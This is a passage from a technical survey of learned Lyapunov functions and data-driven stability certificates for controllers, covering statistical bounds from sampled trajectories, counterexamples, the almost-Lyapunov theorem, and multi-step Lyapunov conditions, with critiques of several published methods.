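The averaged inequality can still bound the expected total cost over a fixed number of steps. If the expected value of V at the end, plus α₃ times the expected total cost, is at most the expected value of V at the start, then the expected total cost is at most that starting value divided by α₃. An engineer can test this inequality by applying ordinary statistics to independent trajectories, without needing a stationary distribution. The result applies only to that number of steps and to starting states drawn from the same distribution. The engineer could also estimate the total cost directly from the same trajectories, without V.

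## What do the samples say about trajectories that were not sampled?

A function V can meet the Lyapunov conditions at every sampled state and still fail elsewhere, because the system may behave differently at states that were not sampled.

### A second resting point between the samples

Take a system with two state variables, x and y. Almost everywhere its velocity is (−x, −y), so the state moves straight towards the origin. The exception is a disc of radius 0.01 around the point (0.5, 0). At a distance d from the centre of the disc, the velocity is

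(−x + 1 − 100d, −y).

The extra term, 1 − 100d, pushes the state away from the origin and rises from zero at the edge of the disc to 1 at its centre. At about (0.505, 0) it cancels the pull towards the origin, so the state can rest there, and nearby states converge to that point.

Let V = x² + y². Outside the disc, its Lie derivative is −2V. Suppose an engineer records 100 trajectories, each starting at distance 1 from the origin in a random direction. Only 0.64% of directions lead into the disc, so the chance that none of the trajectories enters it is about 53%. In that case V has zero loss on every transition, even if the loss penalises any transition on which V falls at a rate below V. But V is not a Lyapunov function on this region, and no function can be, because the region contains a second resting point.

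More training on these trajectories cannot help, because a system without the disc would have produced the same recordings. To rule out the disc with finitely many samples, the engineer would need further knowledge, such as a limit on how sharply the velocity can change between nearby states.

### Why data from a trained controller can miss it

Recorded transitions cluster near the target, and a better controller makes them cluster more. In this example, the distance to the target shrinks like e^(−t), so in a recording 10 time units long, the state is as far out as the disc only for the first 0.7 units. The other 93% of the transitions start too close to the target to give any information about the disc. At 100 transitions per trajectory, the engineer's 10,000 transitions come from 100 trajectories, so there were only 100 chances to find the disc.

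Training also makes the remaining failures harder to find. If many training runs had ended at the second resting point, they would have earned little reward, and training would probably have changed the controller. The failures that remain after training therefore tend to lie where few training runs went, and new runs from the same starting states will rarely go there either.

### What fresh trajectories can show

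Statistics cannot exclude the disc, but it can limit the share of starting states that lead to trouble. Suppose the engineer draws n new starting states independently from a fixed distribution, and V meets its conditions along all n trajectories. If the true probability of a violation were ε, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 1% gives

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n), or about 4.6/n.

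If none of 10,000 sampled trajectories fails, the engineer can say with 99% confidence that at most 0.046% of new trajectories violate the conditions. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trajectories would be below 1%. With 100 trajectories and no failures, the limit is 4.5%, which is too high to rule out the disc. The engineer would need about 720 trajectories for a 99% chance that at least one enters the disc.

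The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, but it requires new trajectories and no longer holds if the engineer chooses V because it did well on them. The engineer can test several candidates on the same trajectories if the candidates share the 1% allowance for error. With 100 candidates, the limit for 10,000 trajectories doubles to 0.092%.

### A bound from the training data

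Boffi and colleagues derive a bound from the training trajectories themselves. The difficulty is that training chose V to fit them. Suppose first that it chose from only M candidates. A candidate with a violation probability above ε passes on all n trajectories with probability below e^(−εn). The chance that any such candidate passes is therefore below M·e^(−εn). Setting this to δ gives

ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n.

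For a million candidates, 10,000 trajectories and δ = 1%, ε is 0.18%, four times the limit from fresh trajectories.

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings of its weights, but similar settings give almost the same V. If V meets its condition with a constant margin γ to spare, sufficiently similar functions meet it too, so a finite set of representatives is enough. Their number grows exponentially with the number of parameters k, which makes ln M roughly proportional to k. Boffi and colleagues carry out a more refined version of this argument. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the probability of a violation on a new trajectory is at most of order

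k·log³n/(γ²n),

plus a smaller term that depends on δ. This expression leaves out constants for the size of the weights and the smoothness of the network. Apart from the logarithms, the bound shrinks like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n that is usual in statistics, because V has no violations on the training data.

The theorem assumes that the starting states are drawn independently from one distribution, that the closed-loop system is deterministic, and that the full state is measured. It also assumes that all trajectories stay within a bounded set, so it cannot be used to show that they do. The network must be smooth and have bounded weights.

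Training must also succeed, meaning that V meets its condition with margin γ at every moment of every training trajectory. A constant margin is again too strict near the target. For example, suppose dx/dt = −x, V = x², and the condition requires V to fall at a rate of at least V. V falls at a rate of 2V, so the spare margin is V. After 8 time units from x = 1, that margin is about 10⁻⁷ and 1/γ² is about 8 × 10¹³, which makes the bound useless unless the recording stops early or the condition exempts a small ball around the target.

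The theorem assumes exact time derivatives along the whole trajectory, but recordings give only estimates. For their pendulum, Boffi and colleagues recorded the state every 0.02 seconds and fitted parabolas to groups of five readings to estimate the derivatives. The statistical argument still holds, because it applies to any fixed rule for passing or failing a recording. But the result covers only the estimated derivative at the recorded times, and V may rise between them.

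The formula also gives no useful percentage for networks of ordinary size. The network that Boffi and colleagues trained for their four-legged robot has about 23,000 parameters. With 50,000 trajectories, k·log³n/n is about 590 before dividing by γ², which is uninformative as an upper bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Even with every omitted constant and γ set to 1, a bound of 1% would require about 33 billion trajectories. For polynomial V in sum-of-squares form, they prove a better bound that grows roughly with d, the number of terms in the underlying list, even though V has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients.

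The theorem establishes that violations become rarer as the data grow, and roughly how fast. Under a stronger stability assumption, Boffi and colleagues also convert the probability into a limit on where V can fail. To measure the actual percentage of violations, they tested V on trajectories they had not used in training.

### The four-legged robot

The simulated robot received a random horizontal push at the start of each run, and a hand-tuned controller returned its legs to their standing position. The state consisted of 16 joint angles and velocities and excluded the body's orientation. Each run lasted 0.4 seconds (200 steps of 0.002 seconds). A trajectory counted as a failure if at any step V did not decrease as required.

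Boffi and colleagues trained V on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 more. Over 30 trials, the median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11% at 99% confidence, which corresponds to about 80 failures among the 10,000. They also trained on 45,000 of the 50,000 trajectories and tested on the other 5,000, as an engineer without a separate test set would. The median bound was then 1.99%. Part of the increase comes from the greater sampling uncertainty of a smaller test set.

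For the damped pendulum, the median bound of 0.46% was the lowest possible with 1,000 test trajectories (4.6/1,000). The median V therefore had no failures on the test set, and a larger test set might have given a much lower bound.

The robot experiment convincingly shows that a V with thousands of parameters can carry over to new trajectories. But the controller wasn't a neural network, and the result covers less than half a second of joint motion that ends near the standing position. The experiment also doesn't show that the robot stays upright, because the state omits the body's orientation.

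### When a few trajectories determine V

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, obtain a bound from training data without counting parameters. They look for a *compression set*, a small group of training trajectories from which the same procedure would have produced the same V. The remaining trajectories did not influence V, so they serve as tests that V passed.

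Suppose we know in advance that five of 1,000 trajectories will determine V. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five, and each choice gives one candidate. If we set M to this number and use the other 995 trajectories as tests, the formula for ε gives a bound of about 4.1% at 99.999% confidence. Rickard and colleagues use a sharper formula from the *scenario approach*, a theory of decisions that must satisfy many randomly drawn constraints. Their formula lets us find the size of the compression set after training.

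The algorithm builds the compression set as it trains. It adds a trajectory only if that trajectory's loss is at least as high as the highest in the set and its gradient does not point the same way as the one the algorithm is already following. If some trajectories still violate the conditions at the end, the algorithm removes the compression set from the data and trains again on the rest. The removed trajectories still count towards the set's size, so harder problems give weaker bounds. In one test, where some starting states led into an unsafe region, the bound was 38.7%, although only 1.3% of new trajectories entered the region.

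The certificates in this work are similar to Lyapunov functions, and they show that a system reaches a goal or avoids an unsafe region within a fixed number of steps. For example, a certificate V showing that the system reaches the goal in T steps must fall at every step by more than 1/T of the total drop required.

### What does V add to counting?

An engineer who only wants to know how often the machine succeeds can run it and count. Whenever V meets its conditions along a trajectory, the trajectory reaches the goal or avoids the unsafe region, as required. The reverse need not be true, since a machine can reach its goal even if V rises on the way. V therefore fails at least as often as the machine does. Rickard and colleagues compared the two approaches on a two-variable system with 1,000 trajectories at 99.999% confidence:

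| Property | Bound from V | Time to train V | Bound from counting | Time to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 2.6% | 4.4 hours | 1.1% | 2.5 seconds |
| Avoids the unsafe region | 4.4% | 2.1 hours | 1.1% | 6.0 seconds |
| Does both | 3.5% | 4.1 hours | 1.1% | 6.0 seconds |

Counting gave the tighter bound in every case, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Rickard and colleagues attribute the difference in bounds to generating a certificate, and find that this difference becomes marginal with enough trajectories.

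A recorded trajectory can show more about its own stability than V does. Boffi and colleagues required their pendulum's V to fall at a rate of at least 0.01·V for 8 seconds, which guarantees a total fall of only 8%. Over the same 8 seconds, damping shrinks the pendulum's small swings about 3,000-fold, and a recording would show this.

V has other uses. Boffi and colleagues applied an unknown mixture of ten oscillating torques to the pendulum and used the gradient of V to learn how to cancel them. The pendulum returned to rest even when they made the torques ten times stronger, whereas without the correction it swung far from rest. An operator can also monitor V while a machine runs, treating a rise as an early warning. Most importantly, if the conditions hold throughout a sublevel set, they apply to every trajectory that starts there, for all time. Counting recorded trajectories cannot show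 this, because every recording ends, but a bound on the share of failing trajectories doesn't show it either.

### One step is not a trajectory

Chang and Gao's method trains on individual transitions, so a natural measure of failure is the share of transitions on which V rises. Suppose that share is 0.1% and each trajectory has 1,000 steps. The failures could all belong to one trajectory in a thousand, which fails at every step, or they could be spread so that every trajectory fails exactly once. The share of trajectories with at least one failure could therefore be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, and it would be 63% if failures occurred independently at each step. To guarantee that at most 1% of such trajectories fail, the average failure rate per step would have to be at most 0.001%.

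The discrepancy can be even larger when the sampled states are distributed differently from the states the machine visits. Suppose an engineer samples uniformly from a disc of radius 1 centred on the target, and V fails only in a ring 0.0005 wide at distance 0.1 from the target. The ring contains 0.01% of the disc's area, but 99% of uniformly chosen starting states are farther out than the ring, and every trajectory from those states has to cross it to reach the target.

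In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) train certificates for systems with known equations and random forces, to show that the system probably reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe region. One of their methods samples states, trains a network in the ordinary way, and then recalculates its last layer so that every sampled state meets the conditions. For a system with ten state variables and a million samples, this took 94 seconds. With at most a one-in-a-billion chance of error, no more than 0.013% of states violate the conditions. Most trajectories could still cross those states, for example if they form a ring, so Kong and colleagues say that their probability of success follows only if the conditions hold there too. Without the recalculation, the network violated a condition at one or more samples in every case they tried.

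Their other method leaves no exceptional set. It divides the region into cells and calculates a bound on the worst violation in each cell. Training then reduces these bounds instead of the violations at sampled points, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold throughout the region. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables, and a five-variable system needed about 342,000 cells and 32 hours.

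Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, work with transitions from a machine whose equations and disturbances are both unknown. From all but a share α₁ of the states in a safe set, they guarantee that the machine stays in the set for one more step with probability at least 1 − α₂. For a barrier function with m adjustable coefficients, this takes

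2·(ln(1/δ) + m + 1)/(α₁α₂)

transitions, where δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong. With m = 9 and the other three numbers at 1%, that is about 292,000 transitions.

Wu and colleagues suggest applying the guarantee again at every step, but acknowledge that it does not cover every trajectory. This is weaker than it may sound, because α₁ measures the volume of the bad states and not how often the machine visits them. The ring example shows that these can be very different. Even if the machine never entered a bad state, a 1% risk at each step would allow it to leave the safe set in almost every run of 1,000 steps.

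Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024), in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, point out that recordings of a given length support guarantees only for that length, unless the engineer knows more about the system. They criticise an earlier method for chaining uniformly sampled one-step transitions, because this violates the assumptions of the statistical bound the method relies on. Testing whole trajectories avoids this problem up to the length of the recordings.

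### Allowing for a model's errors

Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, apply statistics to the errors of a learned model instead of the failures of V. They use *conformal prediction*, which sets a limit on future errors by ranking past ones. The engineer records calibration trajectories that were not used to fit the model and finds the largest gap between the true and predicted velocity on each. With 99 calibration trajectories and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the limit q is the 95th smallest gap. If a new trajectory's gap is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 gaps, it is at most q with probability at least 95%.

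The controller must then make V fall on the model with room for such an error:

∇V · f̂ + cV + ‖∇V‖·q ≤ 0,

where f̂ is the velocity that the model predicts and c is the required rate. As long as the true gap stays below q, V falls on the real machine at a rate of at least cV. The guarantee covers a whole trajectory, but only for the length of the calibration recordings.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 trajectories, the true probability varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so it can be below 95%. The test on fresh trajectories allows for this with a separate confidence level.

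The condition is also hard to meet near the target. For a cart with dx/dt = u and V = x², the condition requires u to be at most −q just to the right of the target and at least q just to the left. Unless q is zero, the action must jump by at least 2q at the target, so a continuous controller can satisfy the condition only outside some interval around the target.

The ranking argument is valid only if the trajectories are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change the probabilities of their gaps. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume this even if different controllers produced the trajectories. But the final controller depends on q, and it may take the machine to states where the model is less accurate. For such cases, they describe a version that gives more weight to calibration trajectories that resemble the new one. The guaranteed probability then drops by an amount that depends on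 the remaining difference between the trajectories, and the engineer has to know or estimate that difference.

### Extrapolating to the worst state

The Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a region if the largest Lie derivative there is negative. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates this maximum for systems with known equations. It runs many searches that climb towards higher values of the Lie derivative, with random noise to help them explore. It divides the searches into blocks, keeps the highest value from each block, and fits a distribution to these values. The distribution comes from *extreme-value theory*, and it describes the maxima of large samples much as the normal distribution describes averages. Its upper end is finite and gives an estimate of the true maximum. *SCORE* accepts the region if the upper confidence limit for this estimate is negative and the distribution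 fits well. A small area around the target needs a separate check.

On a standard two-variable oscillator, sum-of-squares optimisation certified 95% of the true region of attraction. For the same V, the statistical test accepted 83% of the region. The test also accepted a V for a linear system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, while sum-of-squares optimisation worked for at most 20 variables. The test is much faster, but standard matrix calculations already settle the stability of linear systems of this size.

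The searches can still miss a narrow peak. In the disc example, suppose they cover the region between distances 0.1 and 1 from the origin. Outside the disc, the Lie derivative of V = x² + y² is highest at the region's inner edge, where it is −0.02, so the searches move straight inwards. The derivative at the centre of the disc is +0.5, but only about 0.5% of random starting points are in the disc or directly behind it as seen from the origin, and a search with long steps could jump across it. If neither a search path nor the noise leads into the disc, the peak has no effect on the fitted distribution.

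Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence level assumes the searches have explored the region sufficiently, which a finite run generally cannot establish. They call the result a conditional certificate. Their theory also excludes flat peaks.

### When the machine or its starting states change

Any bound from sampled trajectories applies to the closed-loop system that produced them, and a small change to that system can invalidate V. In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021) fitted V to 1,000 trajectories of a damped pendulum, requiring it to fall at a rate of at least 0.4·V. They then increased the pendulum's mass and length by 10% and ran it from 1,000 new starting states. V failed to meet its condition on every one of these trajectories. The modified pendulum is still damped and still comes to rest, so a count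 of successful runs would not have revealed the failure.

To prepare V for such changes, they alternated between fitting it and generating new trajectories under a disturbance that pushes the state in the direction that increases V fastest. The resulting V met its condition along all the trajectories of the heavier pendulum. They also prove that this protection increases the data needed by at most a constant factor, provided that undisturbed trajectories converge towards each other exponentially and the disturbance stays within a preset limit.

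Methods such as Chang and Gao's retrain the controller in every round, so a bound for a fixed closed-loop system does not apply to trajectories pooled across rounds. Switching off the random exploration after training changes the closed-loop system again. A valid test therefore needs new trajectories from the final controller, exactly as the machine will run it.

A change in the starting states is easier to allow for if they stay within the tested region. If no starting state becomes more than K times as likely as before, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of K. For example, if the tested starting states were spread evenly over a region and the machine's will be spread evenly over only a quarter of it, K is 4 and a bound of 0.046% becomes 0.18%. If the machine might start outside the tested region, K is infinite and the bound gives no information.

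K is also infinite if the machine always starts from a single state, since that state had probability zero in the test. In the disc example, fewer than one random start in 150 leads into the disc, but a machine that always starts at (1, 0) gets stuck in it every time.

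## Does the function have to fall everywhere and at every step?

A learned V usually fails to fall at some states, and sampling can at best show that these states are rare. Lyapunov's theorem then doesn't apply, but the system can still settle if V falls enough before and after a brief rise. Some theorems allow V to rise in small parts of the state space, and others allow it to rise for a few steps at a time.

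### The almost-Lyapunov theorem

Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, study a V that falls fast enough everywhere except in a set of small volume. They work in a shell between two sublevel sets, which contains the states with c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. For a chosen rate a, the violation set contains the states in the shell where the Lie derivative V̇ is −aV or higher. V rises at some of these states and merely falls too slowly at others. For a system with n state variables, the theorem requires that

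- each connected piece of the violation set has volume at most ε, where ε is below a threshold ε̄,
- V never rises faster than b in the shell, where b < a·c₁,
- the velocity is not zero anywhere in the shell, so the shell contains no resting point,
- the shell is bounded, and the velocity and the gradient of V are Lipschitz.

There are then constants g and h such that, if a motion starts in the shell with V below c₂ − h·ε^(1/n) − g·ε, V never reaches c₂ and eventually stays at or below c₁ + h·ε^(1/n) + g·ε. The number and total volume of the pieces do not matter.

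The target lies inside the shell's inner edge, so the theorem alone doesn't establish convergence to it. To prove convergence, Liu and colleagues apply the theorem to a sequence of shells c ≤ V ≤ 2c with ever smaller c, and V falls by at least a sixth in each. The permitted pieces must then shrink at least as fast as c^(n/2), which is also how fast the shell's volume shrinks when V is quadratic.

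### Why a small piece does little harm

The proof relies on the Lie derivative changing gradually. As in the bounds on what happens between samples, it changes by at most α = M_V·L_f + M_f·L_V per unit of distance. If V falls much too slowly at some state, it also falls too slowly at all nearby states. More precisely, choose a number η between 0 and 1. If V̇ ≥ −ηaV at a state, then the whole ball around that state with radius

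γ = (1 − η)·a·c₁/(α + ηaM_V)

belongs to the violation set, except for any part that sticks out of the shell.

This ball moves with the state and sweeps out a tube. The tube must fit inside one piece of the violation set, so its volume is at most ε. If its cross-section has area A, its length is at most ε/A. The shell has no resting point, so the state moves at a speed of at least some v > 0 and passes through the piece in time at most ε/(vA).

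This calculation would fail if the tube overlapped itself, since a state circling in a tiny loop could stay in a small piece forever. The minimum speed also prevents this, because it limits the path's curvature to at most L_f/v. For small enough ε, the tube would fill the available volume before the path could bend back on itself.

V is falling at a rate of at least ηac₁ at the start and end of the passage. In between, the Lie derivative takes time to rise towards b and come back down. If the passage is short enough, V falls more near the ends than it rises in the middle, so it decreases overall. Only a motion that starts or stops partway through a piece can produce a net rise in V, which is at most gε, with g = b/(vA). The other loss, h·ε^(1/n), is M_V times the radius of a ball of volume ε, and it keeps the tube inside the shell.

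The argument depends on how long the system stays in the violation set, and limiting the set's volume is a way to limit that time. In *On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs*, Liu and Liberzon limit the time directly, showing that the system is globally exponentially stable if, for all inputs and starting states, the time it can stay in the violation set has a sufficiently small upper bound.

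### A disc that the state passes through

Liu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a system whose state rotates about the origin at 2 radians per second while its distance from the origin shrinks like e^(−t). In a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0), however, the inward motion weakens and, at the centre, slightly reverses. The disc is like the earlier one that hid a second resting point, but here the rotation carries the state out the other side.

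With V = x² + y² and a = 2, the violation set is the disc, whose area is 0.000314. The shell lies between radii 0.7 and 1, so c₁ = 0.49 and c₂ = 1. The other constants are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Lowest and highest speed | 1.4 and 2.24 |
| Lipschitz constant of the velocity, L_f | 90.78 |
| Lipschitz constant of the Lie derivative, α | about 186 |
| Fastest rise of V, b | 0.0128 |
| Tube radius γ, with η = 0.6 | 0.0021 |
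| Threshold ε̄ | 0.000386 |

The disc is just small enough. The theorem's formulas give losses of 0.02 for h·ε^(1/n) and 0.0007 for gε, so every motion that starts in the shell within 0.989 of the origin ends up within 0.715 of it. V falls everywhere within that distance, so the state then converges to the origin. The printed example reports 0.7044 instead of 0.715 because it uses a smaller expression for the first loss.

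A hand calculation gives the same conclusion. The state moves from radius 1 to radius 0.7 in about 0.36 seconds and turns only 41 degrees in that time, so it crosses the disc at most once. The crossing takes at most about 0.0125 seconds, while the tube argument allows for 0.054 seconds. V rises only within 0.0001 of the disc's centre. Liu and colleagues call the threshold rather conservative.

The threshold also depends on how sharply the velocity changes. If the disc were ten times narrower with the same reversal at its centre, its area would shrink a hundredfold. But L_f would grow about tenfold, so the threshold would also shrink about a hundredfold. A smaller violation is therefore no easier to certify if it is also more abrupt.

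### The smallest piece in which V can rise

Suppose V̇ ≥ 0 at some state. Then V̇ is at least −αd at distance d from that state. For d ≤ a·c₁/α, this bound is at least −a·c₁, which is at least −aV throughout the shell because V ≥ c₁ there. So if the ball of radius a·c₁/α around the state fits inside the shell, the whole ball belongs to the violation set.

A piece with less volume than this ball cannot contain such a state in the interior of the shell. If every piece is that small, V falls throughout the interior and the classical argument applies there. The almost-Lyapunov theorem adds to that argument only when a piece has more volume than the ball but less than ε̄.

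In the disc example the ball's radius is 0.0053. The table compares the two limits in that example with those for a hypothetical system that has the same constants but 12 state variables:

| | 2 state variables | 12 state variables |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest piece in which V can rise | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Largest piece that the theorem allows | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁸ |

In two dimensions the useful range spans about a factor of four, but in 12 dimensions it is empty for every choice of η, so any V that satisfies the theorem's conditions already falls throughout the interior. A much smaller b would make the range non-empty, but the volumes would still be tiny.

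Liu and colleagues suggest using random sampling to bound the size of the violation set, which is practical only in low dimensions. A ball of radius 0.1 fills 1% of the unit disc but only a trillionth of the 12-dimensional unit ball. To show with 99% confidence that violations fill at most a trillionth of a region, an engineer would need to sample 4.6 trillion random states and find no violations.

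### The check that Chang and Gao use

Chang and Gao rely on this theorem to argue that their learned critics certify stability. They cover the state space with a grid, compute the difference quotient at the centre of each cell, and mark the cell if the quotient is not below −aV. They then look for a sublevel set with only a few scattered marked cells. They find one for their own pendulum critic, but the V they fitted to a controller trained by plain PPO has too many marked cells for any such set.

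Their restatement of the theorem omits the condition that the shell contain no resting point. Liu and colleagues call this condition crucial, and their earlier conference paper, *On almost Lyapunov functions for non-vanishing vector fields*, has it in the title. A system with one state variable shows why it matters:

dx/dt = −x · min(1, |x − 0.5|/δ).

Suppose the state moves towards zero, but slows down within δ of 0.5 and stops at 0.5. Let V = x² and a = 1, on the shell 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. V never rises, so b = 0, and the violation set is an interval of length δ around 0.5. However small δ is, every motion that starts above 0.5 converges to 0.5 instead of zero.

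Taken literally, the restatement is consistent with this example, because it says only that some threshold exists for each system, and here the threshold could be shorter than δ. But the engineer needs the threshold's value, and the formula in the original theorem makes it proportional to the lowest speed in the shell. That speed is zero here, so the formula correctly gives no guarantee. On a plot, the violation would be a single dot that looks harmless.

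Chang and Gao say that the grid spacing should follow from the Lipschitz constant of the Lie derivative, but this constant depends on the unknown equations of motion. They don't report values for the constant, the grid spacing, or the threshold on the size of a piece. Estimating the constant from samples is risky because samples can miss the places where the motion changes fastest. In the disc example, an engineer whose samples all fell outside the disc would calculate α as about 9 instead of 186.

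The plot can show that the grid is too coarse. If V rises at the centre of a cell, every state in the shell within a·c₁/α of that centre is in the violation set, so a grid finer than that distance would have marks in the neighbouring cells too. A lone mark where V rises therefore means that the spacing is too wide to measure that piece of the violation set, or that the difference quotient is inaccurate. Chang and Gao describe the violations of their pendulum critic as a few dots where the Lie derivative is positive. If these dots are isolated and lie in the shell, they are a reason to refine the grid before accepting the critic.

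### Twelve state variables on a flat plot

Chang and Gao also apply the check to a simulated quadrotor that tracks a horizontal path. Its state consists of three positions, three rotation angles and their six rates of change. They plot the learned V and the region where its Lie derivative meets the condition, and conclude that the almost-Lyapunov conditions hold inside a marked level set.

A surface plotted over a plane shows two state variables and holds the other ten fixed. This slice has zero volume in the 12-dimensional state space, so checking it cannot limit the volume of a violation. If each of the ten fixed variables ranges from −1 to 1, and a Lipschitz bound extends the result to a distance of 0.1 in each, the check still covers only one ten-billionth of the region. A full grid with ten cells per variable would have a trillion cells.

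The motion also generally leaves the slice. A tilted quadrotor accelerates sideways, so within a step or two its velocities and positions move away from the values that were fixed to define the slice. V could fall everywhere on the slice and still rise at most of the states the quadrotor visits next.

The plots show no violation on the slice, where any violation would have refuted the critic. The accompanying trajectory shows that the controller works from at least one starting state. This is useful evidence about the controller, but it is far from establishing the theorem's conditions in 12 dimensions.

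### From rare failures to a fall everywhere

Boffi and colleagues prove a theorem that starts from the share of failing trajectories, which their probability bounds limit. Let ε be the share of starting states, by volume, from which V̇ exceeds −λV at some time. (The printed definition lacks the minus sign, but the proof uses it.) Let r be the radius of a ball with the same volume as this failing set. Then V falls at a rate of at least (1 − η)λV everywhere outside a ball around the target with radius

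r_b = √( β(r) · (B_V + B_q/λ) / (ημ) ).

Here η is any number between 0 and 1, and V is at least μ‖x‖². B_V is the greatest length of the gradient of V, and B_q is the greatest length of the gradient of V's Lie derivative. β(r) bounds how far apart two trajectories can get if they start a distance r apart. The result covers all states on trajectories that start inside the starting region, at least r from its edge.

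The failing set cannot contain a ball of radius greater than r, so every failing starting state has a successful one within a distance of about r. The trajectories from these two states stay within β(r) of each other, so the Lie derivative is nearly the same on both. Far enough from the target, the required fall is larger than the difference between the two derivatives, so the function still falls along the trajectory from the failing state.

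This argument relies on *incremental stability*, which means that trajectories that start close together stay close together. The disc with a second resting point violates this assumption, because two trajectories can start arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of the trapped set's boundary and end half a unit apart.

Incremental stability is a strong assumption here. If one of the two trajectories stays at the target, the assumption limits how far the other can get from it. If β also shrinks to zero with time, as it does in most examples, every trajectory converges. An engineer who can justify the assumption therefore already knows the system is stable, and learns from the theorem where V falls and how fast.

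The theorem also needs very small ε. Take dx/dt = −x on the unit ball with V = ‖x‖², λ = 1 and η = ½. Then μ = 1, B_V = 2, B_q = 4 and β(r) = r, so r_b = √(12r). Suppose an engineer who does not know the equations can only show that at most 1% of starting states fail. In two dimensions, r is then 0.1 and r_b is about 1.1, so the excluded ball is larger than the whole region.

Reducing r_b to 0.1 requires an r of 1/1200. The bound for fresh trajectories without a failure then requires about 6.6 million trajectories in two dimensions and 4 × 10³⁷ in 12. Boffi and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and say that this is unavoidable without further assumptions about the system.

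### Letting V rise for a few steps

Another option is to keep the condition at every state but allow V several steps to fall. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, take this approach for discrete-time systems. Let x₁, …, x_M be the next M states after x. A positive-definite V is a *generalised Lyapunov function* if there are weights σ₁, …, σ_M, none negative and averaging at least 1, such that

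(1/M) · [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

at every state x other than the target. The weights may depend on x. With M = 1 and a weight of 1, this is the ordinary condition.

If all of the next M values of V were at least V(x), their weighted average would be too. So at least one of them is lower. Starting again from that state gives another lower value within M further steps, and so on. V therefore shrinks to zero along a sequence of states at most M steps apart. As in Doban and Lazar's proof, a Lipschitz condition limits how far the state can stray in between, so the origin is asymptotically stable. (Recurrent Lyapunov functions exploit a similar idea.)

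The oscillator from the discussion of time steps shows how this helps. With quarter-turn steps, V = x² + 4y² can nearly quadruple in one step, so it fails the ordinary condition. But it decreases over any two consecutive steps, so it meets the new condition with M = 2 and weights 0 and 2.

When the weights are constant and average exactly 1, an ordinary Lyapunov function is easy to build from V:

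W(x) = V(x) + c₁V(x₁) + … + c_{M−1}V(x_{M−1}),

where cᵢ is now the sum of the weights after the i-th, divided by M. One step changes W by exactly the left side of the generalised condition minus the right, which is negative. For the oscillator, W is V(x) + V(x₁), or about 4.88x² + 4.97y², and its level sets are almost circles. The multi-step condition thus lets a network represent a simple V while the recorded motion supplies the rest of W.

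Long and colleagues construct W differently, using powers of a small constant as coefficients. Their proof drops a positive term, and the method can fail. With weights 0.04 and 1.96, the oscillator's V still meets the generalised condition and the method allows W = V(x) + 0.01·V(x₁), but this W rises from 1.04 to 3.89 on the first step from (1, 0). The stability theorem does not depend on this method.

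A longer horizon makes the condition easier to meet, but it also makes the choice of V matter less. If every motion at least halves its distance from the target within M steps, squared distance already meets the condition when all the weight is on the last step. Checking the condition then amounts to simulating the system and seeing whether it gets closer to the target.

### Starting from the value function

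Long and colleagues use this condition to study controllers already trained with reinforcement learning. The training also produces a value function, which here predicts future cost. This function is a natural candidate for V, but discounting can prevent it from falling, as with the motionless cart, so they add a learned correction to it.

A motivating example is the system x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k with cost x² + u². The optimal controller stabilises this system whenever the discount factor γ is above 1/3. An existing one-step test, which adds a quadratic term to the value function, can prove stability only for γ above 0.809. A two-step version lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

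The example shows that the multi-step test is better than the one-step test, which is conservative because it uses general inequalities in place of the actual closed-loop motion. The example doesn't show the weakness in ordinary Lyapunov functions that the paper suggests, because the value function here is a constant times x², which falls at every step whenever the controller is stabilising.

For nonlinear systems, one network supplies the correction and another chooses the weights at each state. Training penalises states where the weighted average over the next M steps is more than 98% of the current V. The method needs only simulated trajectories, not equations. Long and colleagues tested it on two tasks, swinging a pendulum and a pole on a cart up to the vertical. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth first, which makes it hard to find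 a V that falls at every step.

| Task | Training methods | Horizon M | States tested | States that met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cart and pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

SAC is soft actor-critic, and TD-MPC combines a learned model with planning. PPO is missing from the second row because its controller failed to stabilise the cart and pole from some starting states.

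These results come from sampled states, despite the word "certifying" in the paper's title. If the test states were independent of training, the formula for fresh samples limits the share of violations to 0.046% for the pendulum and 0.00046% for the cart and pole, at 99% confidence. These limits are low, but the theorem requires the condition to hold at every state.

The tests also leave out a ball around the target, because trained controllers often settle near the target instead of on it. The ball's radius is 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole. The larger ball includes states where the cart is centred and the pole is motionless but tilted by up to about 29 degrees. Even if the condition held everywhere else, it would show only that the state keeps returning to the excluded ball.

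### Larger regions, with a proof

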